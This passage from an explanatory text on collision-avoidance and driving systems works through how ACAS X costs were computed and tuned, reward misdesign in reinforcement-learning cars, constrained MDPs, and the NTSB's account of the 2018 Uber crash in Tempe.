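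The system also loses the reward for silence while an advisory lasts. Over 30 seconds the lost reward is 0.003, which brings the advisory's total penalty to about 0.013.

### Filling the table backwards

The expected costs come from dynamic programming, the method of working backwards that the cyclist example applied to two decisions. A simplified case, with illustrative figures and a pilot who responds at once, shows how the method extends to a whole table. The difference in height between two aircraft is measured in blocks, and an NMAC occurs if they are in the same block at closest approach. At each step, an aircraft without an advisory stays in its block with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down one block with probability 0.2 each. An aircraft with an advisory to climb rises one block with probability 0.8, and stays in its block or rises two with probability 0.1 each. Each step with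 an advisory costs 0.01.

| Height above the other aircraft | At closest approach | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 0 | No alert 0, climb 0.01 | No alert 0.002, climb 0.01 |
| One block | 0 | No alert 0.2, climb 0.01 | No alert 0.028, climb 0.011 |
| Same block | 1 | No alert 0.6, climb 0.11 | No alert 0.07, climb 0.029 |

The first column holds only the cost of the outcome. One step before the outcome, an aircraft in the same block as the intruder has a 0.6 chance of staying there if nobody acts. A climb costs 0.01 and leaves a 0.1 chance of an NMAC, for a total of 0.11. A descent costs the same, by symmetry. The computer keeps the lower figure in each row and uses it to fill the next column. Two steps before the outcome, a climb from the same block costs 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.029. At this step, alerting costs less than not alerting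 in the bottom two rows, but more in the top one.

The 2011 table works the same way, in one-second steps covering up to 40 seconds before closest approach. Its 8.7 million states combine the height difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the status of the current advisory, including how many seconds remain before the pilot responds. A table of this kind allows more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe, but a single processor core filled the 2011 table in less than a minute.

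In one simulated encounter, an intruder was climbing at about 1,100 feet per minute. Fifteen seconds in, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so ACAS X advised a descent. Of the descent's 0.012, 0.01 was for issuing the alert and 0.002 was for everything that might follow. The figure for no advisory included the chance of having to alert later. The pilot began to descend five seconds after the alert, the system strengthened the advisory when the intruder levelled off, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a climb after four seconds and reversed it ten seconds later. The aircraft passed 94 feet apart, which counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

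Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos then simulated a million head-on encounters. There were 3 NMACs with the new logic and 169 with TCAS. The new logic also alerted less often, in 69 percent of encounters compared with 99 percent for TCAS. These encounters followed the same model of aircraft motion that the computer used to fill the table, which favours the new logic. A harder comparison used encounters based on nine months of radar recordings. Both systems alerted in about 93 percent of them, and the NMAC rate was 0.0009 with the new logic and 0.011 with TCAS.

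### Alerts that come late or not at all

Two features of the optimised policy can look like faults. The first version never issued a new alert in the last five seconds before a collision. It also delayed alerts when the intruder was at almost the same height, where a collision seems most likely.

The system is silent at the end because, in its model, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond to a first advisory. An alert with four seconds left would therefore come too late to change the outcome, but it would raise the expected cost from p₀ to 0.01 + p₀.

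Real pilots sometimes react faster than the original model assumed. Suppose that a quick reaction with four seconds left would reduce the probability of an NMAC by 0.5. An alert is then worth its cost if more than 2 percent of pilots react that quickly. Later versions of ACAS X account for many different response times and so alert closer to the collision. Lowering the cost of an alert would not have had this effect, because under the original model an alert that late could not prevent an NMAC and so was not worth any positive cost.

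The delay at equal height surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. If the intruder is slightly above, descending is clearly better, and the system can alert early with little risk of having to reverse its advice. But when the two aircraft are level, small random movements decide which one ends up higher. An early alert may send the pilot the wrong way, and a 30 percent chance of a reversal adds 0.003 to the alert's cost. The aircraft may also drift apart without an alert. Waiting a few seconds adds little risk while there is still time to act, so the system waits until one direction is better.

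### Uncertain positions and costs added in flight

TCAS uses a single best estimate of each aircraft's position, whereas ACAS X averages the costs in its table over the possible positions, weighted by their probabilities. In the simplified table, suppose that with two steps to go, the aircraft is two blocks above the intruder with probability 0.6 and one block above with probability 0.4. The expected cost of no alert is 0.6 × 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.028 = 0.0124, and the expected cost of a climb is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.011 = 0.0104. The system should therefore advise a climb, even though no alert would be better in the more likely position.

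When aircraft can turn, nobody knows exactly when they will be closest, or whether they will come close at all. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore compute a probability for each possible time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and use these probabilities to average the vertical costs. If there is a 70 percent chance that the aircraft will not come that close within the period covered, the costs calculated without a collision get a weight of 0.7.

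The costs that ACAS X adds in flight, such as the one on descents near the ground, cover requirements that are hard to fit into the table. Some are high enough to act as prohibitions. If another aircraft has sent the message "do not climb", every climb gets a cost so high that the system will choose something else. Because these costs are added after the optimisation, the system does not account for them in earlier decisions. For example, waiting may have the lowest cost in the table because a descent will still be possible in five seconds, even though the aircraft will then be too low for the system to advise one.

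When there are several intruders, ACAS X looks up the cost of each action against each intruder and picks the action whose worst cost is lowest. This resembles the maximin principle in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for cars. Because ACAS X does not add up the risks, a second, slightly less threatening intruder may add nothing to the cost of an action.

### Nine rounds of tuning

The early penalties produced a safe system that pilots would have found hard to accept. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team revised the logic nine times in fifteen months to prepare it for a flight test.

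In each round, the team set the costs, recomputed the table and ran ACAS X and TCAS through the same simulated encounters. It measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. It also measured disruption, including how many alerts occurred in safe encounters and how far an advisory departed from what the aircraft was already doing. The remaining measures concerned whether pilots would trust the advice, since pilots dislike reversals and are reluctant to follow an advisory that takes them through the other aircraft's altitude. The team listed the measures on which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, identified the costs that affected them, and changed those costs or added new ones.

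The first version of ACAS X had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal. In the end, ACAS X had about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

The first three versions also alerted less often than TCAS but issued more instructions to climb or descend, the most disruptive advisories. In response, the team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. The system then often advised leveling off or limiting vertical speed instead. The final version issued 28 percent fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. Holland and colleagues report the reduction in all alerts as 59 percent in their summary but 50 percent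 in the body of the paper.

ACAS X strengthened its advisories 6 percent more often than TCAS did, although the team's own rule was that it should do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Holland and colleagues attribute the increase to ACAS X starting with the gentlest advisory that should be safe and strengthening it only if the aircraft keep converging. TCAS tends to start with a stronger advisory and weaken it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, while ACAS X did so 14 times.

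The alert figures probably overstate how much ACAS X reduces alerts. They come from more than 100,000 recorded encounters around busy US airports, all of which had triggered a TCAS alert. The recordings therefore reveal the alerts that ACAS X avoids better than any it adds. The team also used them to help tune ACAS X. The safety figures come from a statistical model of US air traffic, so they aren't limited to encounters that triggered TCAS alerts.

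### Induced and unresolved collisions

A collision avoidance system can cause a collision as well as fail to prevent one. Holland and colleagues therefore divide NMACs into two groups. An unresolved NMAC happens with or without the system, and an induced NMAC happens only because the system intervened. The risk ratios were:

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Induced | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Unresolved | 1.90% | 0.67% |
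| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that would occur with no system on board, about 36 occur with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. These totals include both the NMACs that the system fails to prevent and the new ones it causes. ACAS X causes about 8 of its 15. (The published components for TCAS add up to slightly less than its total.)

Induced NMACs are a form of counterfactual harm, with "no advisory" as the default action. This default is fairly natural, whereas the one in the swerving example was open to dispute. Engineers can also observe the alternative, which nobody could do in the swerving example, by replaying each simulated encounter with the system switched off.

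The cost function does not distinguish induced NMACs from unresolved ones, because every NMAC costs 1. Suppose a change to the logic would prevent three unresolved NMACs and induce two others. Minimising the expected cost favours the change, since the total falls by one. If the designers added Richens and colleagues' penalty for harm, they would reject the change at any λ above 0.5. ACAS X has fewer NMACs of both kinds than TCAS, so the penalty would not alter the choice between the two systems. But induced NMACs make up 55 percent of the total under ACAS X, compared with 45 percent under TCAS, and further tuning on the total alone could raise that share. The team guards against this outside the cost function, by giving induced NMACs more attention when it reviews the results.

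### What the adjusted prices mean

The designers freely changed the penalties when the system's behaviour looked wrong, which they would have had little reason to do if the penalties expressed how bad each event is. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos set the penalty for an alert at 0.01 in their first model, tried 0.1 in some experiments, and used 0.001 when they added horizontal movement, though nobody had decided that false alarms were now less annoying.

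The prices work more like controls. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos vary the alert price from 0 to 1 and plot how often the system alerts and how often it prevents an NMAC. The designer can then pick the price that gives the fewest alerts at a required level of safety, or the most safety at a tolerable rate of alerts. A version of the logic that plans for the least favourable of several models of aircraft motion shows the trade in numbers:

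| Price of an alert | Probability of an NMAC | Probability of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.0029 | 83% |

Raising the penalty for an alert tenfold avoids 13 alerts in every 100 of these encounters, but adds about one NMAC for every 50 alerts avoided. That trade-off is much easier to discuss than whether an alert is worth 0.01 or 0.1 of an NMAC. The designers still make a moral judgement, but they make it when they look at the results rather than when they first set the penalties.

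This has advantages over the rules in TCAS. The trade-off is visible, a change in one price carries through the whole policy, and a new table takes minutes to compute. There is also a reference point for choosing the prices, since the new system had to be at least as safe as the one it would replace. That requirement sets a minimum for safety, but it does not determine how much of any further improvement should go into fewer collisions and how much into fewer alerts. The FAA, European authorities, manufacturers and pilots' associations may all want different balances. Katz and colleagues mention preference elicitation as one way to settle this. In this method, analysts infer the balance people want from the choices they make.

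Tuning the penalties can also hide a fault in the model. A 2012 version of ACAS X issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because its model of aircraft motion did not include parallel approaches. A higher penalty on alerts would have reduced these advisories but also suppressed useful ones elsewhere. The designers instead built a separate table for parallel approaches, called ACAS Xo. An outsider who saw only a higher penalty and a lower alert rate could not tell whether the designers had judged the alerts a nuisance or covered up an error.

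Because the penalty for repeated reversals is infinite, the system will never reverse a second time, even when the alternative is a certain NMAC. With a finite penalty, it would do so if that reduced the risk enough. The team had good reason to prevent a sequence of ten reversals, since a pilot who hears contradictory instructions may not follow any of them. The pilot model did not include that confusion, so the penalty had to account for it.

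### Where the versions stand

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, has international approval as an alternative to TCAS. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large aeroplanes carry either system. In the United States, the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, but eighteen months later no manufacturer had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023).

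In the 2026 opinion article *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco says that ACAS Xa is in service and is replacing TCAS as airlines renew their equipment, but doesn't give the number of aircraft. TCAS will remain common for years, so the two systems use the same method to coordinate their advice.

The versions for drones are at an earlier stage. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. EUROCAE published its standard, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)*, in December 2020. Unmanned Airspace reports that FAA equipment rules that took effect in February 2026 include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu. The EU regulation on ACAS Xa does not apply to drones, and according to a guide from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, no variant other than Xa and Xo had approval for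 European airspace when the guide was published.

ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, has a US standard. In late 2024, European industry published an assessment of whether it could work in the EU, according to EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024). Small drones may also need a different definition of an NMAC, the event with the highest cost. The current limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically reflect the size of crewed aircraft. Researchers have proposed smaller distances for drones, which would let them pass closer to each other before the cost applies.

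## When the cost of harm is set wrongly or left out

The ACAS X team could check its penalties against a system already in service, and changed them when the results looked wrong. Researchers who train cars by reinforcement learning have rarely had such a comparison, and many have published crash penalties that are far too small by any human standard. Developers who train a car only on recordings of good driving set no crash penalty. In Arizona in 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian after engineers worried about false alarms had programmed it to hold back its emergency braking.

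### Rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They studied ten more closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, since only one of the ten gave its reward function and related settings in full.

Their simplest test compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues could estimate the total reward for both trips in nine of the ten papers, and in seven of the nine the crash scored higher. (One of the seven was about a racing video game, where this matters less.)

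The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is among the seven. Its reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 for collision damage, the equivalent of a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a 1 km route, the trip that ends in a crash scores 501, compared with 0 for the parked car. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the trip, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. That loss shrinks as the car nears its destination, from 500 points with 500 metres to go to 10 points with 10 metres to go.

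Knox and colleagues worked out how many crashes each paper's reward function would allow for the two papers that passed this test. In one of them, Isele and colleagues (2018) train a car to cross junctions with a blocked view. The car loses 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre left turn that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

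| Trip | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the turn | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |

Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying put are equally good when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful turns for each crash. Counting the half-turn before the crash, the car covers 5.56 turns of 20 metres, or 0.11 km, per collision. Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 120 metres is better than one that never sets off.

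The same figures also make the penalty for a collision low. It equals the penalty for waiting 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds, which is worth $1.11 if a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that a designer can add the parts together without choosing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

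The most cautious of the nine reward functions, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, scores driving above staying parked as long as the car averages more than about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 times as far per collision. Isele and colleagues would have had to raise their collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000 for driving to score below staying parked whenever a car crashed more often than that driver.

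A car trained with a good learning algorithm may crash far less often than these break-even rates, because a policy with fewer crashes still scores higher. But when driving safely takes longer, the low crash penalty means the car will accept a large risk to save a few seconds. The estimates also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, though no plausible change in those would close a 2,000-fold gap.

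Researchers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. An untrained car crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, the car may learn only to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest instead starting training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Bonuses that change the best policy

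Another way to help a struggling learner is reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good results. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. They found bonuses for overtaking and for keeping away from other cars, and penalties for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane.

Such a bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose that overtaking a lorry saves time worth 0.2 points but adds 0.0005 to the chance of a collision, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points. Overtaking then has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the car should stay behind. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 per overtake to encourage confident driving, the value rises to 0.2 and the best policy is to overtake every lorry. The collision penalty hasn't changed, so checking it alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

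In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to give hints without this side effect. The designer chooses a function Φ that scores how promising each state looks, and adds the following to the reward at every step:

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With a discount factor of 1, the terms cancel over the trip, leaving the final Φ minus the initial Φ. If Φ is zero wherever a trip can end, these terms add the same total to every policy from a given starting point, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the lorry example, the car would gain 0.5 when it pulls ahead and lose it at the end of the trip. Overtaking would again be worth −0.3, but the learner would still get early feedback about its position.

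Taking back points when a car moves away from its goal also prevents a well-known loophole. A car that earns points for every metre towards its goal, and loses none for moving away, can drive in circles forever and collect points on each lap. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none of them separated the hints from the true reward or offered a guarantee of this kind.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had set their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the car drove acceptably. The ACAS X team also tuned its penalties, but its computer found the best policy for each set, so the team could trace a change in behaviour to the penalties. When a neural network is trained with a new penalty, its behaviour may change because of a quirk of the learning algorithm or the length of the training run, and the tuned penalty may then work badly elsewhere.

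### Imitation has no price for a collision

A developer can avoid assigning numbers to harms by training the car to copy human drivers. But a path half a metre to the right of the recorded one then gets the same error whether it takes the car onto empty road or into a cyclist, and the recordings contain almost no crashes from which the car could learn the difference.

One remedy is to supply the missing examples. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) collected data on the many ways a drone can crash, and trained its policy on both crashes and safe flights. Another is to correct the policy's mistakes, as in a method called DAgger. The current policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. This teaches the car to recover from small errors, but the car learns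 to weigh harm only if the expert took it into account.

The third remedy is reinforcement learning with a collision penalty. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried this at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their training objective was

expected total reward + λ × (log-probability of the recorded actions)

where λ sets the weight on imitation. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy. In unusual ones, where there is little to imitate, the reward dominates.

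The reward could be simple because the car learned ordinary driving by imitation. At each step, the car loses points in proportion to how far it comes inside a 1-metre margin around the nearest vehicle, so it loses 0.6 points for a gap of 0.4 metres and 1 point for contact. A similar rule covers the edge of the road, with a maximum penalty of 2 points for a car that is a metre or more beyond it. The penalty per step for being a metre off the road is therefore twice the penalty for hitting another vehicle, and the penalty for a collision is the same at walking pace as at 50 km/h.

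Lu and colleagues tested the policies on 10-second traffic scenes and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. They used a separate network to find the scenes most likely to end in a collision or near miss. These are the results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
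|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38 percent fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it failed slightly more often than that method, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered about a tenth less distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance without a major loss of safety, while a large reward made the driving worse.

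Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from each of the two strongest methods, the combined policy and imitation in simulation. The combined policy clipped objects 8 times and left the road twice, compared with 16 and 8 times for imitation in simulation. But in 15 of the combined policy's failures, compared with 6 for the other method, another vehicle hit the car after it had departed from the human driver's path. The simulated traffic followed recorded paths and could not brake, so some of those collisions might not happen on a real road. Others might, since a car that slows unexpectedly can get hit from behind.

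The penalty for coming within a metre is a form of shaping, and it lacks the guarantee described above. A simpler penalty of 1 for each collision or road departure is closer to what people care about. But it led to more failures in Lu and colleagues' tests, because it is easier to learn from a graded penalty for getting too close than from rare accidents.

### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Several recent driving models learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. *CLEAR* (2026) trains on 3.1 million recorded samples and then in 64 copies of the CARLA simulator at once. It rewards progress along the route and reduces that reward for lesser faults. A collision, or running a red light or stop sign, brings a hard penalty and ends the trip. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the collision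 penalty above the penalty for leaving the road, but applies it only once, because the simulator removes vehicles that have crashed. *PerlAD* (2026) uses separate rewards for collisions, lane keeping, progress and distance. With only the distance reward, the driving score was low, because nothing else in the reward discouraged dangerous driving.

*Alpamayo-R1*, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, the model had close encounters in 3.0 percent of simulated tests and left the road in 11.0 percent, each plus or minus 2 points. With that much uncertainty, a one-point fall in close encounters would be hard to tell from chance. When training rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the reasoning improved, but the paths became less accurate and matched the reasoning less well.

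These projects' results can't be compared directly with Waymo's 2.59 percent, because the projects use different simulators and a close encounter is not a collision. None of them measures crashes on public roads.

Collisions also persist after this kind of practice. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and trains it in simulation under a teacher. Over three training runs, the final policy caused 44 front-end collisions. Most of its left-turn collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic. The human driver's timing is known for 35 of the 44, and in 31 of those the car was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. The researchers suspect two causes, the teacher's rule about pace and a minimum speed in the driving software, though no experiment isolated either. If they are right, the rule and the minimum speed pushed the car to keep moving when a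 person would have waited.

Leaving a factor out of a planner's score in effect gives it zero weight, as *AXE* (2026) shows. Its planner scores each candidate path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and resemblance to human driving. The score leaves out comfort, so the ride can be rougher than with a human driver. The planner's training labels also leave out the state of traffic lights, so the car can drive through a red light.

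Developers also have to set penalties for simulated road users. *Apollo World* (2026), from Baidu, first trains these road users to copy recordings, then adds penalties because imitation "do[es] not directly penalize undesirable outcomes such as collisions". The penalty weights are 10 for hitting another road user or crossing a hard boundary, 2 for coming too close, and 0.15 for travelling more slowly than the recorded road user did. If these weights make simulated drivers avoid collisions too readily, a robotaxi that practises among them may learn that others will always give way.

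Computation is another obstacle. According to *OPTED* (2026), reinforcement learning needs a very large number of practice steps, and the computer must generate realistic sensor images for each one. *OPTED* instead uses a teacher that works without images to correct the driving network, in the manner of DAgger. This reduces the computation needed for practice, but the cost of a collision must then be set for the teacher instead of the network.

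### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was following a test route through Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of the car, from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

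| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
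| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and too late to steer round; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the wheel |

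The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The woman died.

The sensors had detected her in time. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software did not predict where she was going. The software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed, so each change erased the evidence that she was moving sideways. It then assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

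Once the software recognised the danger, a rule called action suppression applied. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as its limits allowed to make the impact less severe.

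Uber told investigators that it had introduced suppression because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published before investigators had worked out the details, cites Uber as saying it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour. Either way, the operator was the safeguard, but no alert sounded when suppression began.

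The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and she looked away from the road from 6 seconds to 1 second before the impact. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one.

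### Why suppression looked sensible

Suppose, for illustration, that only 1 in 200 of the emergencies the software detects is real. A needless emergency stop costs 10, partly because the car behind may run into the vehicle, and hitting a pedestrian at this speed costs 10,000. In a real emergency, the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 0.2 if the software brakes immediately. If it waits, the chance is 0.3 when the operator is watching the road and 1 when the operator is not.

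| | Brake at once | Suppress, operator watching | Suppress, operator not watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm (99.5%) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Real emergency (0.5%) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected cost | 19.95 | 15 | 50 |

With an attentive operator, suppression is the better choice because so few of the alarms are real. If more than about 1 in 100 were real, braking at once would be better. False alarms were a reasonable worry. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

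With these figures, suppression has a higher expected cost than braking if the operator is not watching in more than 14 percent of the real emergencies that reach suppression. Operators will be looking away in a larger share of these emergencies than of their time overall, because an attentive operator will usually have acted already. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator in Tempe would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and respond. If operators look away 34 percent of the time, and attentive ones take over early in nine out of ten real emergencies, then nobody is watching in 84 percent of the real emergencies that reach suppression. The expected cost of suppression then rises to about 44, more than twice that of braking.

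The alarm in Tempe also had more evidence behind it than an average one. The sensors had been detecting something on the road for more than four seconds, and it had moved steadily towards the car's lane. Because the software discarded this history, a real hazard looked like a sudden glitch. The history would have justified putting the chance of a real emergency well above 1 in 200.

Finally, the car could have braked gently, rather than either making an emergency stop or doing nothing. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet (74 metres) away. If it had begun to slow then at 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached the point of impact about a second later, at 23 mph instead of 39. By then the woman might have been out of its way. A needless gentle slowdown does far less harm than a needless emergency stop, so it is worth making on much weaker evidence.

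### The limits on braking

Even without the one-second delay, Uber's limits would have prevented the car from braking effectively. With build-up limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With only that limit changed and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 25 mph. On the illustrative injury curve for pedestrians used earlier, the chance of a serious injury is about 0.84 at 39 mph, 0.7 at 35 mph and 0.3 at 25 mph.

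The collision was therefore unavoidable only under limits that Uber had set. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, varying the woman's speed and direction in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

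The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in experimental software. It objected to combining suppression with the rule that the car would not brake just to soften an unavoidable impact, and to removing Volvo's system without fully replacing it. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak supervision by the state of Arizona.

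Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it removed action suppression, let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software keep each object's history when its classification changed. It also restored Volvo's emergency braking and the second operator. In a simulation with the new software, the car began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact.

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased as a result. But Uber was then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. At low speeds, a car has more time to check a hazard, and an unnecessary stop is less dangerous. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the same software would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph, the speed at which Uber had been testing in Tempe.

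## Setting a limit on expected harm

Few people can say how many metres of progress a crash is worth, and many of the penalties that Knox and colleagues examined were far too low. A designer may find it easier to set an acceptable crash rate, such as one per 1,000 trips. The computer searches for the policy that earns the most reward without exceeding that rate.

The model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), which keeps reward and cost apart instead of adding them into one score. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit, the problem is to

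maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Designers usually discount both the total reward and the total cost. The cost can be the number of collisions or the counterfactual harm relative to a default action, and a designer can set separate limits on several costs. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) credit this framework, the constrained Markov decision process, to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

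### Two routes and one limit

Suppose a car can take either of two routes on each trip. Route A earns a reward of 10 and never leads to a crash. Route B is faster and earns 12, but the probability of a crash is 0.002. The limit is 0.001 expected crashes per trip.

Let q be the share of trips on route B. The expected reward is 10 + 2q and the expected number of crashes is 0.002q, so q can be at most 0.5 under the limit. The best policy takes each route half the time and has an expected reward of 11.

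Now suppose the designer removes the limit and puts a price on each crash instead.

| Share of trips on route B | Reward | Crashes per 1,000 trips | Score at a price of 990 | Score at 1,000 | Score at 1,010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 10.01 | 10 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 10.02 | 10 | 9.98 |

With a penalty of 990, the car always takes route B, which leads to twice as many crashes as the limit allows, and with a penalty of 1,010 it always takes route A. Taking each route half the time scores as well as any other policy only when the penalty is exactly 1,000, and even then an agent that maximizes only its score has no reason to choose that policy over the others.

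The jumps are usually smaller when there are many states rather than just two routes. A small change in the penalty for an alert changes the best action in only some of the millions of states in the ACAS X table, so its designers could adjust that penalty until the rate of near mid-air collisions was acceptable. But learned policies can still be very sensitive to the size of a penalty. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle, with a penalty for leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot was outside the safe area very often, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

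### The Lagrange multiplier

The mathematical link between a limit and a price is a function called the Lagrangian. For the two routes it is

L(q, λ) = 10 + 2q − λ(0.002q − 0.001)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a crash. The bracket is the amount by which expected crashes exceed the limit.

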